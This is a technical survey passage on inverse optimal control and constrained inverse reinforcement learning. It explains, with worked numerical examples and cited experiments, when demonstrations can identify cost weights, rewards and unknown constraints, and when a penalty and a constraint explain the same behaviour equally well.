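This count includes no multipliers for the inequality constraint because the derivation replaces each hard limit with a barrier, a cost that grows without bound as the trajectory approaches the limit. The multiplier equals the barrier's strength μ divided by the remaining distance to the limit, so if μ is known, the learner can calculate the multiplier from the recording. Cao, Xu and colleagues then let μ shrink towards zero, which brings back the hard limit.

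In the two-number example, a barrier would make the weights identifiable even at the corner. With μ = 0.01 and weights of 1 and 2, the demonstrator would stop about 0.0025 short of both limits. With equal weights, it would stop 0.0025 short in x but 0.005 short in y. These gaps would determine both the ratio and the scale of the weights. But a demonstrator that goes exactly to the corner leaves no gaps, and ordinary sensor noise would hide gaps this small. The rank condition is therefore best suited to demonstrations from a planning program that uses such a barrier, and is much harder to rely on when the demonstrator is a person.

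Another of their experiments shows that a learner can fit the data without identifying the parameters. When they gave the learner only two sampled moments from each demonstration, its loss fell quickly but its parameter error stopped shrinking. For a simulated quadrotor with four controls and nine unknown parameters, some of them in the dynamics, two moments provide only eight equations, and the error dropped sharply at about three moments.

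### Tests with active limits on a robot arm

In *Inverse Optimal Control for Dynamic Systems with Inequality Constraints*, Chen, Baček and colleagues (2023) measured how active limits affect the recovery of cost weights. They simulated a two-joint arm moving from one pose to another in one second, divided into 100 steps. The cost was a weighted sum of the two squared joint torques, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. They required the estimated weights to sum to one and made each estimate from a short window of the motion.

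The table compares a method that ignores inequality constraints with the proposed method, which includes multipliers for them. It lists root-mean-square errors in the first weight. The adaptive version lengthens each window until the errors in the optimality conditions are very small.

| Speed limits | Valid estimates when ignoring limits | Error, 5-step window | Error, 20-step window | Error, adaptive window |
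|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 of 95 | 0.0006 | 0.0000009 | 0.000000005 |
| Second joint | 68 of 95 | 0.027 | 0.0007 | 0.0000002 |
| Both joints | 47 of 95 | 0.066 | 0.0027 | 0.00001 |

The method that ignores the limits still works in windows where none is active, but it loses half its estimates when both joints have limits. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2020) assumes that the learner knows the limits on the controls. According to Chen and colleagues, its algorithm pauses the estimation whenever a control is at its limit and can't handle limits on the state. Including the multipliers lets the learner also use the parts of the motion where limits are active. Active limits add unknowns, but longer windows supply more equations.

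Chen and colleagues' learner treats the highest and lowest observed values of each variable as possible limits, rather than being given the limits. A nonzero multiplier then indicates that a limit is active. With noiseless data, this is almost as good as knowing the limits. But if a joint stays at one speed throughout a window, the learner needs other information to tell whether that speed is an upper or a lower limit.

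The estimates were accurate in these tests, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique solution. The adaptive version stops based on how well the weights fit, but at a corner, weights that fit perfectly can still be wrong.

### Noise can hide which constraints are active

Those tests used noiseless motions. With noisy recordings, a learner that knows the exact limits can still misjudge when the demonstrator was at a limit. Rickenbach and colleagues address this by replacing each constraint with a penalty. They prove that, for exact demonstrations, the penalty version of the problem returns the same cost weights as the original.

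For noisy demonstrations, the method uses the penalty's average value under the noise. The slope of this average equals the probability that the noise carries a point across the limit. This probability is 50% for a point on the limit, 16% for a point one standard deviation inside it, and about 0.1% for a point three standard deviations inside. A constraint near the trajectory therefore partly influences the estimate, instead of being either active or slack.

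Three methods were compared on simulated systems, each with one known limit on the controls, using ten noisy demonstrations per estimate. The standard KKT method keeps a multiplier only where the recorded point is exactly on the limit. A simple repair also keeps the multiplier where noise has moved the point past the limit, but not where noise has moved it inside.

For a bicycle model of a car, the six true weights were between 3 and 10. With input noise of 5% of the mean input, the average error was 373 for the standard method, 3.2 for the simpler repair and 0.25 for the averaged penalty. With 10% noise, the errors were 435, 67 and 0.64. For an inverted pendulum with 5% noise, the errors were 8.6, 8.5 and 0.86. The simpler repair did slightly better than the averaged penalty on a mass attached to a spring, with an error of 0.39 compared with 0.48.

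When the noise was negligible, all three methods recovered the weights almost perfectly in all three systems. The weights were therefore identifiable, and the large errors came from how the methods handled noise. The averaged penalty reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, and Rickenbach and colleagues note that least-squares estimates from noisy data are generally biased. Their method also requires knowing how large the noise is.

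The learner was also tested with a car length that was wrong by up to 5%. Even with negligible noise, the error was then 2.74 for both the standard method and the simpler repair, and 0.45 for the averaged penalty.

### Potential shaping

Some costs are impossible to tell apart even when no inequality constraint is active. For example, suppose the demonstrator uses a force to speed up or slow down a cart with position p and velocity v. For any number s, we can add 2spv to the cost at every instant and subtract sp² from the cost at the end. Since p² changes at a rate of 2pv, these changes add up to −s times the square of the starting position. The demonstrator can't affect the starting position, so the same actions are best under both costs.

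*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) shows that this ambiguity, called potential shaping, arises in linear systems with quadratic costs whenever there are fewer independent controls than states. The learner then can't determine the full cost from trajectories without knowing more about its structure. For the cart, it is enough to know that the running cost has p² and v² terms but no pv term.

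Even when the constraints are known, the demonstrations have to be varied enough to identify the cost weights. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) proves that a set of cost parameters is identifiable in principle when the control cost is fixed, but requires the data to be "persistently exciting". For example, if a cart always starts at rest at its target, the data don't show how the cost weighs position against velocity.

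The same ambiguity exists in Markov decision processes, where it changes the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s to

r(s, a) + η(s) − γE[η(s′)].

Here η is any function that assigns a number to each state, s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. When these additions are summed along a trajectory, every η term cancels except that of the starting state, so the best policy doesn't change.

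An ordinary optimal policy reveals little else about the reward, because it usually takes a single action in each state. That shows the action is best, but not by how much.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, get a much stronger result by assuming entropy regularisation. This means that the agent receives a bonus for acting randomly, with a known strength β. It then takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often. They prove that the rewards that explain an observed policy π are exactly

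r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and v can assign any number to each state. The last two terms have the same form as potential shaping, so the reward is identified up to potential shaping.

The number of unknowns explains this result. In a grid with 36 states and four actions, the reward consists of 144 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy provides only 108 independent numbers. The remaining 36 unknowns are the values of v.

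The expert's randomness shows how much better one action is than another. In the earlier example of two routes with rewards of 10 and 9, the noisy expert took the worse route 27% of the time. The logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, is about 1, which is the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 110 and 109 would give the same probabilities, so the learner cannot determine the rewards' absolute level. If β were also unknown, the learner could not determine their scale either, because doubling both β and the rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

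### How a safety constraint enlarges the set of possible rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to constrained Markov decision processes, where known limits apply to the expected total of one or more safety costs. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure μ, which records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action. The total reward and the safety costs are linear in μ. The permitted occupancy measures therefore form a set with flat faces, and the expert chooses the μ in this set that maximises

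r·μ − f(μ),

where r·μ is the expected reward and f is a convex regularisation term, such as the entropy bonus with its sign reversed.

Their theorem uses the normal cone at a point μ in the permitted set. It contains every direction in which no permitted point lies further than μ. On a smooth face there is one such direction, pointing outward, and at a corner there is a wedge of them.

The two-number example has the same geometry. The demonstrator would like to move in the direction (4w₁, 2w₂), opposite the cost gradient. On the line x + y = 3, the normal cone is the single direction (1, 1), so the weights fit only if w₂/w₁ = 2. At the corner formed by x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1, the cone contains every direction that points up and to the right, so every positive ratio fits.

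The theorem holds if the permitted set satisfies a mild regularity condition. When f is smooth, it states that an occupancy measure μ is optimal for a reward r exactly when r is the gradient of f at μ plus a member of the normal cone. That member is the sum of three parts:

- any potential shaping term
- any non-negative multiple of the safety cost of each active constraint
- any reduction in the reward of state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

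Entropy regularisation removes the last part, because the expert takes every action with positive probability. The multiples of the safety costs remain whenever a safety constraint is active, so the reward is no longer identified up to potential shaping.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with a single state and two actions. The rewards are 0 for a₁ and 2 for a₂, β is 1, and a safety constraint allows the expert to choose a₂ at most 75% of the time. Without the constraint, the expert would choose a₂ about 88% of the time, so the constraint is active and the expert chooses a₂ exactly 75% of the time.

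1. The gradient of f at (0.25, 0.75) is about (−0.39, 0.71), so a₂'s entry is higher by log 3, or about 1.10.
2. With only one state, potential shaping adds the same number to both rewards, so it can't change this difference.
3. The active constraint allows the learner to add any non-negative number to the reward for a₂.

The learner can therefore conclude only that a₂ is better by at least 1.10. A difference of 200 would fit as well as the true difference of 2, because the constraint would still hold the expert at 75%.

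The active constraint x + y ≤ 3 helped to identify the weights in the two-number example because the unknown multiplier left only the length of the cost gradient undetermined. That length depends on the scale of the weights, which the learner couldn't determine anyway. In the example with two actions, however, β fixes the scale, so the size of the reward difference is meaningful, and the learner can't determine it without knowing the multiplier.

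A learner could ignore the constraint and use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, when f is strictly convex, the constrained expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward is reduced by the multiplier times the safety cost. In the example, the learner would infer a reward difference of 1.10 and reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly. But it would have the wrong reward. If the limit were removed, it would predict that the expert still chooses a₂ 75% of the time, when the expert would actually choose it 88% of the time.

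Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learner can recover it exactly if no nonzero combination of the features equals a potential shaping term plus a combination of the safety costs. The learner can check this condition from the features, dynamics and safety costs before it sees any demonstrations. The proof assumes a strictly convex regularisation, such as entropy, that makes the expert take every action with positive probability.

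The example with two actions fails the test whatever the features are. Potential shaping and the safety cost together can produce any pair of rewards, so no feature can be distinguished from them. In a grid with 36 states, four actions and one safety constraint, the reward has 144 dimensions. Potential shaping accounts for 36 of these and the safety cost for one more, so up to 107 independent features could pass.

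Imitating the expert doesn't require this condition. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound how many demonstrations the learner needs for its policy to score almost as well as the expert's under the true reward, in the same environment and with the same constraints. With ten features of size at most 1 and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, about 19,200 sufficiently long demonstrations ensure that the learner scores within 0.1 of the expert with 95% probability. The guarantee holds even when many different rewards explain the expert's behaviour.

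## Why one behaviour fits many pairs of cost and constraint

A learner can often identify the cost weights if it knows the constraints, or the constraints if it knows the weights. If it knows neither, it must infer both from the same demonstrations. Many pairs of cost and constraint may then explain the behaviour equally well, and more data does not always narrow down the possible pairs.

### Three explanations for one choice

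In the two-number example, the demonstrator had a target of (4, 2) and chose (2, 1). Each row of this table gives weights and a half-plane that explain the choice exactly.

| Weights | Constraint | Cost gradient at (2, 1) | Constraint gradient | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2x + y ≤ 5 | (−4, −2) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 2) | x + y ≤ 3 | (−4, −4) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| (1, 4) | x + 2y ≤ 4 | (−4, −8) | (1, 2) | 4 |

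In every row, the constraint gradient times the multiplier cancels the cost gradient, and (2, 1) lies on the boundary. The cost and the half-plane are convex, so the KKT conditions are sufficient, and (2, 1) has the lowest cost of any permitted point in all three cases. Even a learner with noiseless data from a perfect demonstrator can't reject any of the three pairs of cost and constraint.

The three explanations differ in which other points they forbid. Only the constraint in the top row forbids (3, −0.5), and only the one in the bottom row forbids (1, 1.8).

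The ambiguity arises because the choice of (2, 1) supplies only two numbers, while the learner has three unknowns: the weight ratio, the slope of the boundary and its offset. For any positive weights, the learner can tilt the boundary to match the cost gradient and then shift it to pass through (2, 1). If the constraint had to have the form x + y ≤ b, only a weight ratio w₂/w₁ of 2 would fit.

### A second demonstration

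Now suppose the same demonstrator gets a new target, (3, 3), and chooses (1, 2). This choice is consistent with the true weights and the true constraint, because 1 + 2 = 3 and the cost gradient is again (−4, −4). For unknown weights, the gradient at the new choice is (−4w₁, −2w₂), the same as at the old choice. Whether the new choice determines the ratio of the weights depends on which constraint shapes the learner allows.

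If the safe set is a half-plane, its boundary must pass through both choices. The only such line is x + y = 3, so the ratio is 2.

The learner reaches the same ratio if it assumes only that the safe set is convex, which means that the straight line between any two safe points is also safe. In the original task, the demonstrator could then have moved from (2, 1) towards (1, 2), which changes the cost at a rate of 4w₁ − 2w₂ per unit that x falls and y rises. The demonstrator stayed at (2, 1), so this rate can't be negative, and the ratio is at most 2. In the new task, it could have moved from (1, 2) towards (2, 1), which changes the cost at a rate of 2w₂ − 4w₁. This rate can't be negative either, so the ratio is at least 2.

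The argument breaks down if the boundary may bend both inwards and outwards, because the points between the two choices may then be unsafe. For any positive ratio r, consider the constraint

y ≤ 3 − x + 2(1 − 2/r)(x − 1)(x − 1.5)(x − 2).

The constraint's boundary passes through both choices with a slope of −2/r at each, as stationarity requires. When r = 2, the last term vanishes and the boundary is the true straight line. For any other positive r, the boundary is a wavy curve, but the first-order conditions still hold at both choices.

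For some ratios, including 1, this curve bends so sharply at (1, 2) that the choice there isn't a local optimum. But the learner can replace the curve with a boundary that is straight near each choice and bends only between them. Both choices are then local optima for every positive ratio.

If the demonstrations are assumed to be globally optimal, they bound the ratio w₂/w₁. The learner has seen the demonstrator use both (1, 2) and (2, 1), so it knows that both are safe. In the original task, (1, 2) would have cost 9w₁, and the demonstrator chose a cost of 4w₁ + w₂ instead, so the ratio is at most 5. In the new task, (2, 1) would have cost w₁ + 4w₂, and the demonstrator again chose a cost of 4w₁ + w₂, so the ratio is at least 1. Any ratio from 1 to 5 remains possible, because a constraint that permits only these two points would explain both choices.

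| Assumption | Values of w₂/w₁ that fit | What the learner can conclude about the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | 2 | The safe set is exactly x + y ≤ 3 |
| Convex safe set | 2 | Every point with x + y > 3 is unsafe, and the line between the choices is safe |
| Any shape, global optima | 1 to 5 | The two choices are safe, and some cheaper points are unsafe |
| Any shape, local optima | Every positive ratio | The two choices are safe |

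With a convex safe set, the learner identifies the weights but not the constraint. The true safe set might stop just below the line between the two choices or extend as far as the half-plane.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help if the boundary can take any shape and the demonstrated choices are only local optima. Each demonstration can reach a new point on the boundary where the slope is also unknown, so the learner can still fit any ratio by assuming a slope that matches it. Identifiability therefore depends on which costs and constraints the learner allows, as well as on how much data it has.

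### A price that looks like a limit

Allowing more costs creates a different ambiguity. Suppose the learner's list of cost terms also includes x + y, with an unknown weight w₃. If x and y are quantities of two goods, the constraint x + y ≤ 3 is a ration of three units, and w₃ is a price per unit.

Take w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 4, with no constraint at all. In the original task the best choice solves

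2(x − 4) + 4 = 0

4(y − 2) + 4 = 0,

which gives x = 2 and y = 1. In the new task, with its target of (3, 3), the same prices give x = 1 and y = 2. A demonstrator who pays 4 per unit therefore makes the same two choices as one with a ration of three.

A price alone fits both demonstrations if it equals the ration's Lagrange multiplier, which happens to be 4 in both tasks. Any lower price, down to 0, also fits if the ration is in force with a multiplier of 4 minus the price. The two demonstrations still fix the ratio w₂/w₁ at 2, but they don't determine whether there is a limit. A task with a different multiplier would distinguish a pure price from a pure ration.

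### When a reward can absorb a constraint

The same thing can happen in constrained Markov decision processes, where, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show, a constrained expert can behave exactly like an unconstrained one with a penalised reward. If r is the true reward, Ψ the safety cost and ξ* ≥ 0 the multiplier, the penalised reward is

r − ξ*Ψ.

This result, their Proposition 3.4, needs two conditions. The first is Slater's condition, which here means roughly that some policy can try every action and still respect the limits. The second is that the regularisation term f is strictly convex, which rules out ties between different occupancy measures. An entropy bonus satisfies the second condition.

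The proof has three steps.

1. The constrained problem is convex, so under Slater's condition the learner can replace the limit by a charge of ξ* per unit of safety cost without changing the best achievable value. This is called strong duality.
2. The expert's occupancy measure is then also a best solution of the problem with the charge.
3. Because f is strictly convex, that problem has only one best solution, so it must be the expert's.

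In the earlier example with two actions, the multiplier is about 0.90. This is the true reward difference of 2 minus 1.10, the reward difference that explains the behaviour without a constraint.

If these conditions hold and the learner's class of rewards includes r − ξ*Ψ, behaviour in one environment, under one set of limits, cannot show that a constraint exists. Even unlimited data would not help, because reward r with the constraint and reward r − ξ*Ψ without it predict the same probability for every action.

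A counterexample in the same paper shows that the equivalence fails without regularisation. There are again two actions, now with rewards of 0 and 1, and the agent may choose the better one at most 75% of the time. The constrained agent's only optimal policy is to choose it exactly 75% of the time. If a penalty on that action replaces the limit, an unconstrained agent always chooses it when the penalty is below 1 and never does when the penalty is above 1. At exactly 1, the two actions are equally good, so every policy is optimal, including those that break the limit.

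A penalty can thus make the 75% policy optimal, but not uniquely so. A steady 75-25 split is therefore some evidence of a constraint, because an unregularised agent without one always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the split would be an odd coincidence. This inference only works if the learner knows that the expert gets no benefit from randomness, since an entropy bonus would make the same split unremarkable.

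An absolute ban is also an exception when the expert has an entropy bonus. If a rule forbids an action entirely, no permitted policy can try every action, so Slater's condition fails. No finite penalty can reproduce the ban exactly, because the expert would still take the forbidden action occasionally. But the difference may be too small to observe. In the earlier example of two routes with rewards of 10 and 9, the noisy expert would still take the short route about once in 8,100 trips if it carried a penalty of 10. A learner with a few dozen demonstrations could not realistically tell this penalty from a ban.

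### What a restricted class of rewards can reveal

The requirement of a rich reward class matters in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested it in their grid of 36 states, with two known safety constraints and the expert's exact occupancy measure as data. They compared a reward class with a feature for each of the 20 edge states to one with a feature for every state, and ran the learner with and without the constraints.

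The table shows the total absolute difference between the expert's occupancy measure and the one that the learned reward produces under the original limits.

| Reward class | Learner uses the constraints | Learner ignores the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 20 features | 0.0000000096 | 0.095 |
| 36 features | 0.0000017 | 0.0093 |

When the learner ignored the constraints, the richer class reduced the error by a factor of ten. In theory it could have eliminated the error, because both safety costs depend only on the state, and the class can represent any function of the state. The remaining error probably comes from the numerical method.

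A poor fit without constraints can therefore suggest that a constraint exists, but only if there is good reason to trust the learner's restricted class. With the 20-feature learner, the poor fit could equally mean that some features are missing from the list. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also ran the test with sampled demonstrations and a fixed limit on the size of the reward weights. The learner that ignored the constraints again had a large policy error. They attribute this error to the bounded rewards' inability to account for the constraints.

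### Does a learner need a separate constraint?

If a penalty can replace a constraint, it may be simpler to learn only the penalty. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue for this approach in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They still assume that the learner knows the task's reward and needs to infer only the safety part.

Standard methods for this problem contain three nested searches. Write J(π, f) for the expected total of a function f under policy π, π_E for the expert's policy and c for the unknown safety cost. The learner looks for

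max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

The inner search finds the policy that scores highest under the current penalised reward. The outer searches adjust the penalty so that the expert scores as well as possible relative to that policy.

The safety cost c and the multiplier λ appear only as the product λc. Suppose the class of safety costs is a convex cone, so it includes every non-negative multiple of each of its members. Searching over c alone then covers every possible product, so the learner can drop λ. This leaves two nested searches, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Neural networks whose output must lie between 0 and 1 don't form such a cone, because doubling an output could take it out of range. One version that Hugessen and colleagues tested therefore lets the output grow and penalises any cost the network assigns to the expert's behaviour.

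The approach was compared with a standard method that uses multipliers, on five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most of which had to obey a limit on their position. The most developed version of the approach earned significantly more reward before its first violation than the standard method did by all four summary statistics, and had significantly fewer episodes with violations by three of the four.

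In further tests on the half-cheetah, where 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories broke the constraint, both methods kept violations near zero. The simpler method earned more reward each time, but the difference was statistically significant only at 20%.

These results show that good performance doesn't require a separate multiplier. Removing it may not have caused the improvement, though, because the two methods also trained their policies with different algorithms and the results varied widely between runs. Hugessen and colleagues say they can't conclude that the simpler approach is always better.

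In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine the same choice theoretically. They call the simpler approach inverse reward correction, because it adds a correction to the known reward until the expert's policy is optimal. Any correction that leaves no action better than those the expert takes counts as a solution.

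A learner inferring an explicit constraint first uses the known reward to sort the actions that the expert never takes. If an action would earn more reward than the expert's policy, the constraint must forbid it, just as it must forbid a lower-cost trajectory. Otherwise, the reward alone explains why the expert avoids the action, and the constraint should add no further cost.

This sorting makes explicit constraints harder to learn. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples the learner needs is larger for explicit constraints than for reward correction by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 this factor is 100, though other terms in the two bounds also differ. Because these are only upper bounds, the larger one doesn't show that every problem needs more data with explicit constraints. In their grid-world experiments, reward correction did converge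 faster in the environments where the learner trained.

The argument for explicit constraints is that a learned penalty may fail to enforce the limit in a new task. Hugessen and colleagues had claimed that their method is no worse in this respect. They propose treating the learned function as a constraint again and finding a new multiplier for each task, whereas Yue and colleagues assume that the correction carries over unchanged as part of the reward.

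Their proposal works most easily for an absolute limit, where the total safety cost must be zero, because rescaling the cost function leaves that limit unchanged. For a budget, such as at most three units of energy on average, the learner has found λc but still needs λ to work out the corresponding budget, 3λ. Liu and colleagues point out that finding λ amounts to solving the original constrained problem, so this approach may not be any simpler.

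The two sides thus disagree mostly about how to store and reuse a constraint once the learner has isolated its effect. Both use the known reward to isolate it. If the reward is unknown, inverse reinforcement learning recovers only the combination r − λc. In the two-action example, the learner then can't tell a reward difference of 2 with a penalty of 0.90 from a reward difference of 5 with a penalty of 3.90.

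### Preferring one explanation to another

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is hard to say whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. For simplicity, they assume the reward is known. They say that learning rewards as well, or several constraints at once, would require a way to specify a preference for particular combinations of reward and constraint.

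Their method repeatedly finds the best policy under the current constraint, then raises the safety cost of the policies found so far while keeping the expert's expected total cost within its limit. They prove that an idealised form of this process ends with the expert's behaviour if only one policy can achieve the expert's reward, but they do not prove that it ends with the expert's constraint. The learned constraints were nevertheless close to the true ones in four simple simulated environments, with mean squared errors between 0.02 and 0.08.

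Gaurav and colleagues also expect that, if the demonstrations are suboptimal, their method would learn a different constraint under which the demonstrations are optimal. A constraint can absorb errors in the assumed reward or in the demonstrator's execution, just as a reward can absorb the effect of a constraint.

Some methods learn both the cost and the constraint. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Shicheng Liu and Minghui Zhu that searches for a reward r and a safety cost c, and whose policy maximises the expected total of r − c plus an entropy bonus. Adding the same function to both r and c therefore leaves the policy unchanged. The learner can choose between such pairs only if it restricts r and c to different kinds of function.

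An earlier method by Park and colleagues imposes a strong restriction of this type. It divides each demonstration into segments and assumes that the reward in each segment is 1 at a goal state and 0 everywhere else. Such a reward cannot represent a preference against particular places along the route, so the learner has to attribute detours to constraints. This is reasonable for a robot arm that moves between fixed positions, but if a driver avoided motorways because they preferred scenic roads, the method would infer that motorways were forbidden.

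A more general preference is for simplicity. Scobee and Sastry argue that a simple reward with a set of hard constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly than a reward alone. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) argues that learning rewards and constraints together gives simpler rewards that explain expert behaviour better. In reinforcement learning, the usual rule is to choose the smallest constraint that accounts for the data. Liu and colleagues illustrate why such a rule is needed even when the reward is known. In their example, three different sets of forbidden states explain the same path, but the expert took extra steps to go around only one of them.

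Preferring simple explanations helps less when the cost is also unknown. In the two-number example, each of the three constraints that explain the choice (2, 1) forbids a half-plane, and none of these half-planes contains another, so none is the smallest in that sense. When the learner compares a ration with a price, preferring the smallest constraint favours the price, because that explanation needs no constraint, but preferring the fewest cost terms favours the ration. Both explanations fit the two demonstrations perfectly, so the learner's choice between them depends on its prior assumptions about the demonstrator.

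## Information that separates the cost from the constraints

A third demonstration could show whether the demonstrator in the two-number example faces a ration or a price. Suppose the target is (1, 1). A ration of three units makes no difference here, so a demonstrator who faces only the ration chooses (1, 1). With the same weights of 1 and 2, a price of p per unit would move the choice to (1 − p/2, 1 − p/4). If the demonstrator chooses (1, 1), the learner can conclude that the price is zero.

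This demonstration still doesn't determine the ratio of the weights, because the demonstrator would choose (1, 1) with any positive weights. To find the ratio, the learner needs a different kind of information.

### Learning the weights where the constraint is slack

If all the unknown constraints are slack on part of a trajectory, their multipliers are zero there, so the learner only has to find the cost weights under the known constraints.

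The learner can analyse such a stretch separately because of Bellman's principle of optimality. Any part of an optimal trajectory is itself the best path between that part's first and last states. An obstacle elsewhere may affect where the part starts and ends, but it doesn't change the best path between those two states.

*Inverse Optimal Control from Demonstration Segments* (Jin et al., 2020) turns each segment into a linear condition on the weights and combines the conditions from all available segments. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control With Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2021) tested how long a segment has to be. For a simulated pendulum, about half a second of motion was enough to recover the cost, as long as the method fixed both ends of the segment. Two methods that treated the end of the segment as the end of the task failed to recover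 the cost even from much longer recordings.

When the constraint is unknown, so are the places where it is slack. Chaubey and colleagues' method searches for segments that seem to follow different weights from the rest.

1. Take every run of three consecutive points and fit cost weights to it by minimising the stationarity error. Include multipliers for the known constraints but none for the unknown ones.
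2. Scale each segment's state weights by its control weights and add them up, which gives one number per segment. Where the unknown constraint is slack, these numbers should nearly agree. Where it is active, its push distorts the fit.
3. Run a statistical outlier test on the numbers and discard the segments that stand out.
4. Pool the remaining segments from all the demonstrations and fit a single set of weights to them.
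5. Treat these weights as exact and search for the unknown constraints with a mixed-integer linear program.

The last step needs one further condition, because a path recorded at separate moments can round the corner of a box without any recorded point touching one of the sides. The position of that side would then be undetermined. Chaubey and colleagues therefore require a box to extend at least as far as every point where a path touches one of its other sides.

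In the eight simulated obstacle scenes, this method restored the IoU to 0.994, and the first four steps recovered the weight ratios with an error of about 7 × 10⁻¹³. The segments without an active obstacle were exactly optimal, which made outliers easy to detect.

An experiment with a real robot arm was a much harder case for the outlier test. A person guided the arm by hand so that a ball dropped from a cup into a bucket, and the learner had to infer a box-shaped set of forbidden combinations of sideways position and tilt. The test flagged many segments where no constraint was active, because the person's movements were locally suboptimal there. In one demonstration, the numbers for these segments were hard to tell apart from those for segments where the constraint was active.

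Chaubey and colleagues report that the method nevertheless found the correct constraint, partly because several demonstrations left enough good segments for estimating the weights. They give no measure of the error in the learned box, and they acknowledge that the outlier test needs to be more robust. Wrongly flagging a segment as an outlier only wastes data, but missing an active segment lets the unknown constraint distort the weights. The test also relies on active segments being unusual. If a demonstrator follows a wall for most of its route, the segments along the wall are the typical ones and the free segments look like outliers.

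### Slack stretches must still involve a trade-off

Part of a demonstration can be unaffected by the unknown constraint and still give no information about the weights, as with the choice at (1, 1). To give information about the weights, it must involve the demonstrator giving up some of one aim to get more of another. In the two-number example, a known limit can force this trade-off. The unknown constraint, x + y ≤ 3, is slack in every row of this table.

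| Target | Known limit | Choice | Values of w₂/w₁ that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | None | (1, 1) | Every positive ratio |
| (4, 2) | x ≤ 0.5 | (0.5, 2) | Every positive ratio |
| (4, 2) | x + y ≤ 2 | (4/3, 2/3) | 2 |

In the last row, the cost gradient at the demonstrator's choice is (−16w₁/3, −8w₂/3). The known limit has equal coefficients on x and y, so the two components of the gradient must be equal, which gives w₂ = 2w₁. The cost gradient at the original choice of (2, 1) must then point along (−1, −1), so the learner can infer x + y ≤ 3. The limit x ≤ 0.5 doesn't help because it restricts only x.

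The dynamics of a moving system usually force a trade-off between goals. For example, a vehicle can't reach its target quickly without accelerating hard, so its acceleration shows how much the driver values speed relative to saving effort.

A learner that can choose its tasks could start with ones that require a trade-off far from the unknown constraint, then choose ones where the constraint limits what the demonstrator can do. The active method of Qiu and colleagues chooses only the second kind of task because it takes the cost as given. They contrast it with earlier methods that choose demonstrations or queries to learn an unknown reward.

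All of this assumes that the demonstrator has the same cost in both places. A driver who steers gently on an open road may care much less about comfort when squeezing past a lorry. If the learner applies the open-road weights there, its cost is misspecified where it infers the constraint.

### Restricting the possible constraints

A learner that has a short list of possible constraints doesn't first have to find the parts of a demonstration where no constraint is active. Menner and colleagues build this list from the data by taking the convex hull of all the observed states and controls, the smallest convex set that contains them, and treating each of its sides as a candidate constraint. They then fit the cost weights and constraint multipliers together, and keep each candidate whose multipliers add up to more than a chosen threshold.

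Suppose the learner in the two-number example has seen the choices (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), for targets of (4, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 1). The convex hull is a triangle, and its sides provide three candidates:

x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1.

The constraints x + y ≤ 3 and y ≥ 1 are both tight at (2, 1), where stationarity gives them multipliers of 4w₁ and 4w₁ − 2w₂. Multipliers can't be negative, so w₂/w₁ is at most 2. At (1, 2), the multiplier on x ≥ 1 is 2w₂ − 4w₁, so the ratio is at least 2. The ratio must therefore be exactly 2, which makes the multipliers on x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 zero. The learner keeps x + y ≤ 3 and discards the other two.

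In the pendulum test, the motor's torque could not exceed 5 newton-metres in either direction. The torque was at its limit in one direction until 0.96 seconds. For segments that began before then, a method without candidate constraints got the cost weights wrong, while the method with candidates recovered both the weights and the limit. For later segments, the method with candidates correctly gave the highest observed torque a multiplier of zero. It never learned the limit in the opposite direction, which the torque never reached.

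Menner and colleagues also applied the method to three people, each of whom moved one end of a jointed object 15 times to correct a disturbance by a robot. The multipliers on the shoulder angles were by far the largest, and those on the elbow angle were zero. Including the constraints reduced the average prediction error by 17% to 25%. The error fell from 0.96° to 0.78° for the most predictable person and from 3.26° to 2.45° for the least predictable.

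Better predictions don't establish that these were real limits. The candidate limits are the most extreme angles that the person reached, and if the cost omits discomfort that grows as the shoulder rises, that discomfort could also produce a positive multiplier. The method also fixed the arm's final position at its measured value, which helped the predictions.

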